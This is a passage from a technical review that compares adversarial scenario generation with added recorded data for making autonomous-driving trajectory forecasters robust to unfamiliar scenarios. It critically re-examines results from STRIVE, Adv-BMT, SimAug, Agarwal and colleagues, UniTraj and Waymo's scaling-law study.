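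The program rejects crashes in which the new car's approach is implausible, either because the car barely moves before the impact or because its path bends too sharply. The limit on bending is 0.8 units of heading change per unit of distance. If these units are radians and metres, the limit allows a turning radius of 1.25 metres, much tighter than an ordinary car can manage, so this check removes only the worst paths. An optional last step lets the surrounding traffic react to the new car.

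Liu and colleagues trained a driving policy rather than a forecaster, though they mention forecasters among the systems that lack crash data. The policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for progress and penalties for crashes and leaving the road. They trained one version on 500 recorded Waymo scenes and the others on the same 500 plus a generated variant of each. In the preprint, adding the Adv-BMT variants reduced the crash rate from 14% to 11% in 100 recorded validation scenes, and from 30% to 25% in generated versions of those scenes. These gains are modest compared with the spread between eight training runs, which was about 2 percentage points for the recorded scenes and up to 5 for the generated ones.

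The result on recorded scenes is encouraging because Adv-BMT did not generate those scenes. It still isn't a natural OOD test, because the training and validation scenes both come from Waymo. Liu and colleagues also did not try adding 500 more recorded scenes, although Waymo has hundreds of thousands. They did try adding variants from three earlier generators, including STRIVE, and these gave crash rates between 12% and 14% on the recorded scenes. A larger training set was therefore not enough by itself to produce the full gain, at least when the extra scenes came from those generators.

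### Difficulty against realism

All three methods limit the adversary to motion that is roughly possible for a car, make it follow some of the rules of the road, and keep it close to recorded driving by editing a real scene or using a model trained on real traffic. Loosening these limits makes failures easier to find but lets in more impossible scenarios. When Bahari and colleagues dropped their speed limit for bends, the share of fast scenes in which LaneGCN left the road rose from 85% to 92%. The rule-based method's share also rose, from 1% to 3%, which suggests that some of the new bends were impossible at those speeds.

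STRIVE's traffic model was trained on data without collisions, so a strong penalty for unlikely behaviour made crashes hard to produce. Rempe and colleagues therefore relax the penalty for whichever car is closest to crashing, though its path must still obey vehicle dynamics. They compared STRIVE with a method that controls one car's acceleration directly and has no traffic model. STRIVE's attacking cars accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 metres per second squared) and hit the edge of the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5% of cases). More of its crashes were also avoidable (83.5% against 73.4%).

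Adv-BMT goes further in making scenarios difficult. In a comparison on 500 scenes, it produced the intended crash in every attempt, compared with 47% to 58% of attempts for STRIVE and the two other methods. But its attacking cars hit other traffic in 39% of cases, more than with any other method. Predicting backwards appears to be part of the problem. On a Waymo benchmark for the realism of simulated traffic, the network scored 0.75 when predicting forwards and 0.55 when predicting backwards (higher is better). The backward predictions scored much worse on avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

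More recent work still treats realism as unsolved. *RCG* (2025) describes scenarios from earlier generators as too aggressive and chooses attacks partly by how closely they resemble real unsafe driving. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of adversarial optimisation. Its network learns from both simulated and real data to transform ordinary scenes into dangerous ones, rather than searching for a failure. Realism matters even more for a forecaster than for a policy, because the forecaster learns to predict the invented motion.

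### Generated scenarios with a known future

Some generated data avoid the problem by changing only things that don't affect the future. *SimAug* (Liang, Jiang and Hauptmann, 2020) studied models that predict where pedestrians will walk in a video. These models often do badly on video from an unfamiliar camera. Liang and colleagues used paths that people had recreated from real surveillance video in CARLA, a driving simulator, and filmed each path from four simulated camera positions. The pedestrian's path is the same in every recording, so the correct future in each view can be calculated from geometry.

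SimAug is partly adversarial. For each path, it finds the view on which the current forecaster does worst. It then makes a small change to the original view that pushes the forecast towards the answer for the difficult view, and trains the forecaster on a weighted blend of the two views and their futures. Training used no real video. Liang and colleagues tested the forecaster on three collections of real video: VIRAT/ActEV (surveillance cameras), Stanford Drone (cameras looking straight down) and Argoverse (cameras on moving cars). The table gives average displacement errors in pixels for a single forecast.

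| Training on simulated views | VIRAT/ActEV | Stanford Drone | Argoverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 26.2 | 21.9 | 69.1 |
| Flips and random jitter | 25.8 | 23.7 | 70.9 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 25.1 | 21.0 | 72.8 |
| SimAug | 21.7 | 15.7 | 67.9 |
| SimAug without the adversarial change | 23.1 | 17.4 | 68.0 |
| SimAug with views chosen at random | 23.0 | 19.6 | 68.6 |

Stanford Drone and Argoverse are natural OOD tests, since their places and cameras differ from those in the simulation. VIRAT/ActEV is an easier test because the simulated paths came from that collection. SimAug cut the error by 28% on Stanford Drone but by only 2% on Argoverse, where the camera moves. Ordinary adversarial training cut the error by 4% on Stanford Drone and made forecasts 5% worse on Argoverse. Most of SimAug's gain remained when Liang and colleagues removed the adversarial change, so choosing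 difficult views and blending them mattered more than the small targeted changes. On Stanford Drone, choosing views at random reduced accuracy more than twice as much as removing the adversarial change did.

SimAug had mixed results against training on real video. On VIRAT/ActEV, its error was 21.7 pixels with simulation alone, compared with 18.5 for the same underlying network trained on real video from that collection. On Stanford Drone, counting the best of 20 forecasts, SimAug's error was 12.0 pixels, compared with 14.8 for the network trained on real drone video. Training with SimAug and then on the real video gave the lowest errors on both, 18.0 and 10.3 pixels, but the test scenarios were then no longer unfamiliar.

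*R3ST* (2025) also combines synthetic scenes with real motion. It places vehicle paths recorded by drones in a computer-generated 3D environment, because motion from simulators and AI models tends to look unrealistic. The scenes have new images but no new driving behaviour.

Another way to keep the recorded future is to delete things that had no effect on it. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each of a set of Waymo scenes and mark every road user that might have influenced the self-driving car. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant, and the researchers deleted the rest. They did not choose the deletions to make a particular forecasting model fail, so the altered scenarios are not adversarial.

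Deleting irrelevant road users from a scene should not affect the forecasts, but it changed those of a model called MultiPath++. The average error of the best of its six forecasts rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because improvements in 43% of scenes offset much of the worsening in others. The average size of the change, whether for better or worse, was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error.

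Roelofs and colleagues then trained a model on scenes with some road users deleted. The main training set had no labels showing which road users were irrelevant, so they compared two rough ways of choosing which to delete, using a version of MultiPath++ that forecasts every road user. Randomly deleting surrounding road users of any kind raised the model's error on unaltered scenes from 0.900 to 0.948 metres. Deleting only stationary ones lowered it to 0.819, and lowered the error on scenes without irrelevant road users from 0.945 to 0.837. They suspect that stationary road users are less likely to matter. If so, random deletion sometimes removes the car that made a driver brake but keeps the braking, so the model trains on braking with no visible cause.

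When they instead used human labels to choose the deletions, on about 30,000 scenes, the error fell from 0.395 to 0.373 metres on unaltered scenes and from 0.408 to 0.389 metres on altered ones. In a separate experiment, training on more of the Waymo data, without any augmentation, also made the forecaster more accurate and less sensitive to the deletions. All of these tests used Waymo scenes, either as recorded or with road users removed, so they provide little evidence about new cities.

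### Training forecasters on generated rare scenarios

*Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (Park, Surana and colleagues, 2025) introduces GALTraj, a method that generates new futures specifically for training forecasters. GALTraj first trains a forecaster normally for two-thirds of the planned training. It then creates variants of the recorded scenes where the forecaster makes large errors, and repeats this as the forecaster changes. This is close to adversarial training because the forecaster's errors determine what it is trained on next, but GALTraj does not try to maximize the forecaster's error on the variants.

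The new futures come from a diffusion model, a network that starts with noisy trajectories and removes the noise step by step. Starting from pure noise would mostly produce common behaviour, so when the forecaster got a road user badly wrong, Park and colleagues add only a little noise to that road user's recorded future. This keeps the result close to what really happened. They add more noise to the road users that interact with it, and start the rest from pure noise while steering them away from collisions and off-road driving. For example, a rare U-turn remains a U-turn while the traffic around it varies.

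At this stage, the variants still have the recorded history. Park and colleagues move the time window forward, so that part of the generated motion becomes history and the forecaster gets new inputs as well as new targets. They also reduce the weight of older training data, but only down to a minimum, so that the forecaster doesn't lose accuracy on ordinary driving.

They tested this with QCNet and another forecaster, MTR, on scenes from Waymo and Argoverse 2, and report better forecasts for both difficult and ordinary scenes. They gave every method the same number of training scenarios per round, and one comparison method only repeated the difficult recordings more often. This helps separate the effect of new variants from the effect of more training on hard cases. However, the difficult scenes are rare cases from the same datasets, so the gains do not show that a forecaster would work well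 in a new city or with a new sensor.

Recordings of real crashes could provide a more demanding test. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) extracts trajectories from such recordings and uses them to develop a forecaster. Training a forecaster on generated near-crashes and then testing it on these real trajectories would show whether the generated futures resemble what drivers do when a crash is close.

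## What happened when the two options were tested side by side?

The direct evidence in forecasting comes from one paper, in which Agarwal and colleagues used lane changes and artificial time series to compare adversarial training with added data. Two of the same researchers made a similar comparison for robots that steer by camera images. That evidence is less direct but includes more numbers.

### Training on the cost of a bad forecast

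A forecast for a self-driving car matters because a controller acts on it. The controller tries to keep a quantity called the control cost low, for instance a sum of penalties for straying from the desired path and for accelerating hard. If the forecast is wrong, the controller picks worse actions than it would have picked had it known the true future, and the difference between the two costs is the extra control cost. Agarwal and colleagues build their training objective around it. In outline, the objective is

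extra control cost + squared forecasting error − penalty on the adversary

As in the penalised form of adversarial training, the forecaster tries to make this total small and the adversary tries to make it large.

Forecast errors of the same size can lead to different extra control costs. Suppose a controller chooses an action u for a future value y, and its total cost is (u − y)² for missing y plus u² for effort. Its best action is half the value it expects. If the true value is 4, a perfect forecast leads to u = 2 and a cost of 8. A forecast of 6 leads to u = 3 and a cost of 10, so the error adds 2. Now suppose misses matter a tenth as much, so the total cost is 0.1(u − y)² + u². The same error then adds less than 0.04. The mean squared error is 4 in both cases.

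An adversary with this objective therefore focuses on the errors that would make the car drive badly. Including the forecasting error also trains the forecaster to predict the rest of the future accurately.

The objective also complicates the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues scored their forecasters on extra control cost and forecasting error combined, but they do not state which loss they used to train the competing forecasters. If they used squared error alone, part of any advantage for the adversarially trained forecaster could come from being trained on the measure used in the test.

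### Taking turns, and where it stops

Training alternates between updating the adversary's parameters by one step to raise the total, with the forecaster fixed, and updating the forecaster's parameters by one step to lower it, with the adversary fixed. Unlike PGD, which starts a new search for every history, this method trains a single network to distort all of them. The trained network takes little compute to apply, but it may miss the most damaging change to a particular history.

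If neither network can improve its result by a small change to its own parameters, training has reached a local Nash equilibrium. Write V for the total, θ for the forecaster's parameters and φ for the adversary's. At an equilibrium (θ*, φ*),

V(θ*, φ) ≤ V(θ*, φ*) ≤ V(θ, φ*)

for every θ near θ* and every φ near φ*. Nobody can try every nearby setting of a neural network, so Agarwal and colleagues use a test that needs only the slopes and curvatures of V at one point. All slopes must be zero. In addition, V must curve upwards or be flat when the forecaster's parameters change, and curve downwards or be flat when the adversary's do.

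They present these conditions as sufficient for an equilibrium, but they are only necessary. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, prove that every local equilibrium satisfies them, and that guaranteeing an equilibrium requires strict curvature, with no flat directions. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) restates sufficient conditions for games like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, if V = θ³ − φ², then at θ = 0 and φ = 0 both slopes are zero, the curvature in θ is zero and V curves downwards in φ, so the point meets the necessary conditions. But the forecaster can lower V by moving θ slightly below zero, so the point is not an equilibrium.

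Many neural networks could never pass the strict test. They commonly use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving those out of it leaves every forecast the same, so V is flat along that direction unless training also penalises large weights.

For unfamiliar scenarios, this gap in the theory matters less than the fact that V is an average over the training scenarios, which are all lane changes below 35 metres per second. Even a true equilibrium would only mean that neither the forecaster nor its adversary could improve its average result on those scenarios by changing alone. Experiments are needed to show how the forecaster performs at higher speeds.

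### Four forecasters, two experiments

Agarwal and colleagues trained four versions of the forecaster in each experiment. They trained one on the original data alone and the other three on the original data plus extra examples, with the same number of extra examples for each. The extra examples were more data from the same source for one version, copies with random noise for another, and examples altered by the adversary for the robust version.

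The artificial series came from ARIMA, a standard statistical model that builds each new value from a weighted sum of recent values and random shocks, usually after taking differences between neighbouring values. The experiment used 4,000 series for training and 1,000 for testing. The shocks had a noise level of 0.01 in the familiar series and 0.05 in the OOD ones. The lane-change experiment used 500 training scenarios and 100 test scenarios, with the fast lane changes as its OOD test.

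Added data helped slightly on familiar test data in both experiments. On the tests that used out-of-distribution data and histories altered by the adversary, the forecaster with added data did worse than the one trained on the original data alone. Robust training beat random noise by 50.81% on the noisier series and by 30.14% on the fast lane changes.

These percentages do not measure the gap between robust training and added data. The paper's abstract gives the 30.14% as an improvement over "baselines", but in the text it is an improvement over the random-noise version only. The result for added data appears in a figure, without a number. The figure shows which forecaster did better on the fast lane changes, but a team could not use it to work out how many extra recordings would help as much as robust training.

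The random-noise version may also have been a weak baseline, because its noise had a variance of 1. In a simpler series than those in the experiment, where each value is 0.9 times the last one plus a shock of 0.01, readings typically lie within about 0.02 of zero, or 0.2 if the 0.01 is a variance rather than a standard deviation. The noise is much larger than these readings. If half of the training histories are clean, half carry this noise, and the targets stay the same, the best linear rule multiplies the last reading by less than 0.1 instead of 0.9, so the history has almost no effect on the forecast.

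A neural network can perform better by giving more weight to small readings than to large ones. But the out-of-distribution (OOD) series vary more widely than the familiar ones, so such a network might discount the readings required to forecast them.

A similar problem may affect the lane changes. If the noise was in metres and the time steps lasted a tenth of a second, a car's apparent speed would typically jump by about 14 metres per second from one step to the next, whereas a penalty restrained the adversary. To isolate the effect of targeting, the random changes would need to be about the same size as the adversary's, so some of the 50.81% and 30.14% could reflect noise of the wrong size.

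### Where the lane changes came from

The abstract describes the lane changes as real-world data, but they come from a simulator. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues collected the 1,105 trials for *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), to study how two drivers negotiate when one is entering a highway and the other is leaving it. The trials came from 19 pairs of people, an average of about 58 per pair, so the 100 test scenarios are much less varied than they would be if each came from a different pair.

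The size of the collection also limited how much data could be added. If each trial supplied one scenario, then after using 500 for training and 100 for testing, Agarwal and colleagues had at most 505 left for the added data and the fast lane changes combined. They could therefore at most roughly double the training set, and they tried adding only one amount. A team with access to Waymo's hundreds of thousands of scenarios has a different choice because it could add far more.

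Schmerling and colleagues chose this manoeuvre because its outcome is ambiguous: a driver may speed up to pass in front of the other car or brake to let it go first, and the choice can look random to an observer. They therefore built a model that samples many possible futures, and they warn that assuming a single outcome has proved dangerous when critical outcomes are left out. The network in the comparison has only two layers and predicts one future. Training on squared error pushes that prediction towards an average of the two outcomes, and more recordings of the same kind would only make the estimate of that average more precise. A modern forecaster that predicts six candidate trajectories might make better use of the extra recordings.

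### Was it overfitting?

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the poor result for added data to overfitting, but they did not test this. More examples from the same source usually reduce overfitting, because accidental quirks differ from one example to the next and tend to cancel out. The improvement on familiar data also fits with a reduction in overfitting.

They may have meant that the forecaster became too specialised in familiar conditions. This can happen if, for instance, extra data lets the network rely on a regularity that holds only at ordinary speeds. To show this, they would have needed to train on several amounts of data and find that the OOD error kept rising as the amount grew. With only one amount, a difference between two training runs could produce the same result.

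The ARIMA experiment can help identify the cause because the correct forecasting rule is known. In the simplified series above, the best forecast is 0.9 times the last reading, whatever the size of the shocks, so it is 0.018 after a reading of 0.02 and 0.09 after a reading of 0.1. Larger shocks increase even a perfect forecaster's errors, but they do not change the rule, and the same is true of ARIMA models in general. If only the noise level changed between the two tests, a forecaster that had learned the linear rule would have needed no adjustment. Any failure beyond the unavoidable increase in error must then come from how the network extends what it learned to larger readings.

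Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied this problem in ReLU networks. Along any straight line leading away from zero, the output of such a network soon becomes linear, often close to the edge of the training data. The network therefore predicts most curved relationships wrongly outside the training range. It can predict linear ones correctly, but it may learn the wrong slope. They proved that a two-layer network converges to the correct linear rule everywhere as the training data grow, provided that the training inputs cover every direction around zero. In their experiments, the error outside the training range was small when this condition held and much larger when one input never varied or some inputs were always negative.

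By this account, more same-source data should eventually have helped with the noisier series. The shocks push the readings up and down at random, so the histories cover every direction in principle. But neighbouring readings tend to be similar, so histories that zigzag sharply are rare and some directions are thinly covered. Several thousand series may have been too few for the network to learn the rule in those directions. If so, the experiment added too little data to help, but adding data is not inherently harmful.

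Adding data is less promising for lane changes. Every car moves forward, so its speed along the road is always positive, and Xu and colleagues found large errors when inputs were restricted in this way. Subtracting the average from each input before training would reduce this problem. Predicting where a car will be if it keeps its speed is a linear task, but predicting whether it will give way is not. More recordings below 35 metres per second would help little with either task if they left the same directions in the input space uncovered. Covering those directions is a bigger obstacle than collecting enough examples. For a network with 160 inputs, like the lane-change forecaster, the theory of Xu and colleagues implies that 320 well-chosen examples are enough to learn a linear rule exactly. However, their inputs would have to point both ways along 160 mutually perpendicular directions, which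 recorded driving never does.

The theory is only a guide to these experiments, because its proofs assume extremely wide networks and very small training steps. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) still treats the result as established, but cautions that it does not automatically extend to the smoother units that many current networks use. In one case it describes, the behaviour of a single smooth unit suggests that a network's output should flatten out on one side of the data and diverge on the other, but measurements show that the output diverges on both sides.

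Adversarial examples could help with extrapolation by moving some histories outside the recorded range, in directions that the original data barely cover. This would explain why robust training did well in both experiments, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The same comparison with camera images

*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) trained a network to predict the points a robot should pass through next, using a camera image and the robot's recent path. A controller then followed those points. This is a related problem, because the network plans the robot's own movements instead of forecasting someone else's, but the comparison is very similar. It covers original data, added data from the same or a very similar source, randomly altered data and adversarial data. It also includes CURL, a method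 that trains a network to recognise altered versions of an image as the same image.

Their adversary works on a compressed description of the scene. An image generator turns a short list of numbers, v, into an image, and the adversary changes the list to v̄ so as to minimise

−J(v̄) + κ · ‖v̄ − v‖²

where J is the control cost and κ sets the price of moving away from the original scene. It takes between 5 and 15 steps for each image and keeps the version with the highest cost. The search happens once, against the network trained on the original data, and the network then trains on the results. Unlike in the lane-change study, the adversary does not adapt as the network improves.

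There were three tasks. In a simple one, a robot had to find its way around ellipses on a flat surface. In another, a simulated arm reached for a ball among boxes. The OOD scenes in these two tasks had larger and closer obstacles. Because the adversary's changes could make the old path wrong, a conventional planner with full knowledge of the obstacles supplied a new one. The same planner produced the correct answers for the ordinary scenes, so its paths are right by definition in these tasks. In the third task, an aircraft in a flight simulator had to follow the centre line of a runway. The network trained on afternoon images, and the OOD test used night images.

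Across the three tasks, the control cost on out-of-distribution scenes was 29.1% to 36.2% lower with adversarial data than with standard random augmentation, over five training runs with different random seeds. On adversarial test scenes, it was 36.2% to 49.9% lower. On familiar scenes, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the networks trained on added, randomly altered or CURL-processed data.

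These percentages again leave out added data, but Agarwal and Chinchali also counted collisions for the simple task. The table shows how many of 2,200 test scenes in each group contained at least one collision.

| Training data | Familiar scenes | OOD scenes | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 original scenes | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
| + 10,000 similar scenes | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
| + 10,000 randomly altered scenes | 321 | 489 | 933 |
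| + 10,000 adversarial scenes | 334 | 422 | 623 |

In the only numerical comparison between the two options in either study, adversarial data led to 130 fewer collisions than added data on the OOD scenes (422 instead of 552), a reduction of 24%. A gap of that size is unlikely to come from the choice of test scenes. Agarwal and Chinchali give the improvement as 30.8% because they divide the difference by 422 instead of 552. If they calculated the control costs in the same way, the range of 29.1% to 36.2% corresponds to reductions of about 23% to 27%.

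Added data cut collisions by 19% on familiar scenes and by 6% on unfamiliar (OOD) scenes, although the 6% drop is only 33 collisions and could be due to chance. Agarwal and Chinchali write that the network with added data gives highly variable results on unfamiliar scenes because it overfits to the original data. The collision counts don't support that explanation, since this network did at least as well as the original one in every column. They also differ from the lane-change result, where added data made the forecaster worse on unfamiliar scenarios.

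Random alterations also did better than added data on the OOD scenes, accounting for 63 of the 130 collisions avoided. The other 67 are the best available estimate of how many collisions targeting the alterations prevented. But the kinds of alterations used could also explain these 67. The random ones changed only brightness, contrast and blur, whereas the adversary could change the size and position of the obstacles, which is exactly how the OOD scenes differed from the training scenes. A fairer control would have moved and resized the obstacles at random, with the planner supplying new paths.

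The training sets sometimes differed in size. For the robot arm, Agarwal and Chinchali added 30,000 similar scenes or 20,000 randomly altered ones, but only 10,000 adversarial ones. The model trained with the adversarial scenes still had the lowest control cost on OOD scenes, so its advantage in that task did not come from having more data.

The aircraft result is the hardest to interpret. The network that steered the aircraft was originally trained without night images, but Agarwal and Chinchali had trained the image generator on every condition, including night. The adversary could therefore add night-like scenes to the training set. In a plot of the compressed images, the adversarial ones are close to the real night images, and the randomly altered ones are further away. The network given more original data received morning images, which look much like afternoon ones.

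This task thus compares morning images with examples from a generator that had already been trained on night images. The 36.2% reduction in control cost shows that an adversary can find useful scenes in such a generator, but not that it can prepare a network for conditions nobody has recorded. A team that had night images could simply have trained the network on them. Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge the problem and say that it affects only the aircraft task, although they also write that they trained the generators for all three tasks on all the datasets.

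### Later work

A limited search found no replication of the lane-change experiment and no later forecasting study that compares a model trained on adversarial scenarios with one trained on added recordings. The search did not cover research on general time series or weather, where such a comparison may exist.

*STEP* (2025), a later platform for comparing trajectory forecasters, offers evidence on the data side of the question. In tests where an attacker shifted the recorded positions, larger and more diverse training sets reduced the damage. Added data can therefore provide some of the protection that adversarial training is meant to give, though size and diversity increased together, so their effects can't be separated. The forecaster's design also mattered a great deal. When the attacker could move positions by up to 1 metre, ADAPT's error rose by about 34%, while the errors of AutoBot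 and Wayformer rose more than sixfold. Because designs can differ this much, it is risky to generalise from the small networks in the lane-change study.

The cross-dataset tests by Yao and colleagues also examined how the representation of trajectories and the augmentation of data affect errors on unfamiliar scenarios.

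## When does more original data help on unfamiliar scenarios?

In the lane-change study, added data made forecasts of unfamiliar scenarios worse, but Agarwal and colleagues tried only one amount of it on one small network. Other researchers have varied the amount and kind of recordings on a far larger scale. None of them trained a forecaster against an adversary for comparison, so their results don't show which option is better. Their results suggest that extra recordings often help on unfamiliar scenarios, and that how much they help depends on what they contain.

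### Moving between three driving datasets

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) put nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo into one format. Every forecaster received 2 seconds of history and predicted the next 6, for vehicles only. The three datasets contain just over 2 million trajectories in total, and with a fourth, nuPlan, they cover 15 cities. The table gives results for MTR, the largest of the three forecasters in the study. Each figure is the final error in metres for the best of six predictions, including a Brier penalty of up to 1.

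| Training data | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Among the forecasters trained on a single dataset, the one trained on the same dataset as the test always did best. MTR did worse on nuScenes after training on 1.8 million Waymo trajectories than after training on 32,000 nuScenes trajectories. The other two forecasters, Wayformer and AutoBot, showed the same pattern.

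Pooling the datasets cut the error on nuScenes by 21% and on Argoverse 2 by 4%, and left it unchanged on Waymo. However, the pool included training data from all three, so the bottom row is not an OOD test. To run one, Feng and colleagues would have had to train on two datasets and test on the third. The row does show that more varied data can improve forecasts on a familiar dataset when training data from that dataset are scarce. Only 1.6% of the pool came from nuScenes, yet MTR did much better on nuScenes when trained on the pool than when trained on nuScenes or Waymo alone.

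The gain on nuScenes was largest for uncommon manoeuvres. The error fell from 8.13 to 2.98 for U-turns to the right and from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for driving straight on. Feng and colleagues also sorted scenarios by how far a simple extrapolation of the car's motion misses the true endpoint. Where the extrapolation missed by 30 to 50 metres, pooling cut MTR's error from 4.52 to 2.97. In the hardest cases, where it missed by 50 to 100 metres, pooling 2 million trajectories cut the error only from 4.25 to 4.20.

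The benefit also depended on the model and how it was trained. AutoBot gained only 9% on nuScenes, and Feng and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to its size (1.5 million parameters, against MTR's 60 million). When they trained AutoBot on Waymo first and then on Argoverse 2, instead of mixing the two, its error fell by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but rose by 0.52 on Waymo. Pre-training on 30,000 scenarios from a rule-based traffic generator had almost no effect on nuScenes (3.56 with it, 3.55 without), which they attribute to the generated traffic being too simple and too unlike real driving.

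### Separating size from variety

Waymo is the largest of the three datasets and, by Feng and colleagues' measures, the most varied. The share of trajectories that are turns is about twice as large in Waymo as in the other two, and 24% of its trajectories fall in the easiest difficulty band, compared with 42% for nuScenes and 46% for Argoverse 2. To separate the effects of size and variety, Feng and colleagues retrained AutoBot on 30,000 random trajectories from each dataset. Comparing those results with the ones for the full datasets also shows the effect of adding more data from the same source.

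| AutoBot's training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, 30,000 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Argoverse 2, 180,000 | 4.35 | 2.51 | 4.43 |
| Waymo, 30,000 | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| Waymo, 1,800,000 | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |

More training data from the same source reduced error in all four OOD tests, usually by a little less than on the source dataset itself. With six times as much Argoverse 2 data, error fell by 13% on Argoverse 2, 7% on nuScenes and 13% on Waymo. With sixty times as much Waymo data, it fell by 23% on Waymo, 16% on nuScenes and 20% on Argoverse 2. The lane-change result was the opposite, but it came from a much smaller experiment. These reductions are unlikely to be noise from single training runs, because for nuScenes, where the full dataset is hardly bigger than the sample, the results from the two differ by at most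 0.02.

This approach requires a lot of data, though. AutoBot's error on Argoverse 2 was 3.23 after training on 1.8 million Waymo trajectories and 2.90 after training on 30,000 from Argoverse 2 itself. A team that knows where its forecaster will be used, and can record there, needs far fewer recordings.

The content of the original data mattered as well as the amount. With 30,000 trajectories from each dataset, training AutoBot on Waymo gave better results on nuScenes than training on Argoverse 2 did (4.42 against 4.67), and better results on Argoverse 2 than training on nuScenes did (4.04 against 4.48). These gaps of 0.25 and 0.44 were smaller than the gaps of 0.62 and 1.25 with the full datasets, so roughly 60% of Waymo's advantage came from its size and the rest from its content. Content includes everything other than size that differs between the datasets, such as sensor noise, so the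 variety of manoeuvres may explain only part of the remainder.

Comparing cities within one dataset removes some of those differences. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot separately on 10,000 nuPlan samples from each of three cities. The Pittsburgh model had an error of 2.4 in Pittsburgh, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The Boston model had an error of 2.2 in Boston but 4.1 in Pittsburgh, although traffic drives on the right in both cities. So a new city can be a large shift even without new traffic rules, and transfer can work much better in one direction than in the other.

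### When the larger dataset seemed to transfer worse

Yao and colleagues found that forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 transferred better to Waymo than Waymo-trained forecasters did to Argoverse 2. They had expected the reverse, because they had 472,235 training samples from Waymo and only 199,908 from Argoverse 2. One of their forecasters, EP-Q, represents paths as smooth polynomial curves. When it was trained on Argoverse 2, its average error with a single candidate was 0.022 metres lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. When it was trained on Waymo, its error was 0.643 metres higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo.

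Yao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the poor transfer. The first is that their conversion made the Waymo task too easy. The creators of both datasets looked for moments when a road user brakes, accelerates or turns in response to others, and in Waymo these moments tend to come after the first 1.1 seconds. Yao and colleagues extended the Waymo history to 5 seconds to match Argoverse 2, which probably moved many of these manoeuvres from the future into the history. To check, they compared how far each car travelled in the next 4.1 seconds with how far it would have gone at constant velocity. The results were more spread out with the original short history, so the converted task is easier, but this doesn't show that the easier task caused the poor transfer.

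The other hypothesis is the difference in sensor noise: Waymo's cleaner tracks give a forecaster no practice with the noise in Argoverse 2.

A simpler explanation accounts for much of the result. EP-Q's error in metres for every combination of training and test data can be calculated by taking its error when trained and tested on the same dataset and adding the reported change.

| EP-Q's training data | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
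|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.161 | 1.139 |
| Waymo | 1.464 | 0.821 |

Yao and colleagues compare errors along the rows, where the test data change. Comparing down the columns keeps the test data the same and changes only the training data. Training on the other dataset raised EP-Q's error by 0.303 metres on Argoverse 2 and 0.318 metres on Waymo, so it lost about as much in both directions. The contrast between −0.022 and +0.643 arises mostly because Argoverse 2 was harder to forecast, even for a forecaster trained on it. Forecast-MAE, another of their forecasters, had nearly the same increase in both directions along the rows, which means that it transferred better from Waymo when compared down the columns. MTR also transferred better from Waymo in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

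Even so, having more than twice as much data gave EP-Q no clear advantage. The swap cannot show why, because size, noise, maps, selection rules and test data all changed together. The Argoverse 2 results also come from an earlier study with a different prediction horizon. Yao and colleagues say their hypotheses need controlled experiments. To isolate the effect of size, they could have trained one version on a random 199,908 of the Waymo samples and another on all of them, then tested both on Argoverse 2.

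One of their comparisons adds same-source training examples without adding recordings. Each scenario is scored on one road user's future, but a forecaster can also learn from the futures of everyone else in the scene. For forecasters trained on Waymo, weighting all road users equally in training cut the best-of-six average error on Argoverse 2 by about 10% for EP-Q and 7% for QCNet. QCNet's error fell slightly more on Waymo than on Argoverse 2, so the gap between the two grew from 0.349 to 0.351 metres. Yao and colleagues therefore describe QCNet as less robust with the extra examples, even though its error fell on both datasets.

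### Hundreds of thousands of hours

The largest study of driving data comes from Waymo's own researchers. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 541 million training examples. They trained 84 networks of different sizes and modelled the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other symbols are constants to fit. More data shrinks the last term and a larger network shrinks the middle one. Neither can reduce E, the part of the future that the history does not determine. For each tenfold increase in computing, the best use was to make the network about 4.3 times as large and the number of examples about 2.8 times as large.

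As computing increased, the loss fell steadily, as did distance errors and the number of failures when the networks drove a simulated car. But these are ID tests. Baniodeh and colleagues measured the loss on validation data and describe no change of city or sensor between training and testing. They chose the simulated scenarios to be interesting and diverse, so the scenarios are harder than a random sample but still in distribution. The formula also describes only the loss on further data from the same source. On data from elsewhere, the constants could be different, and the part of the loss that more data can't remove could be much larger.

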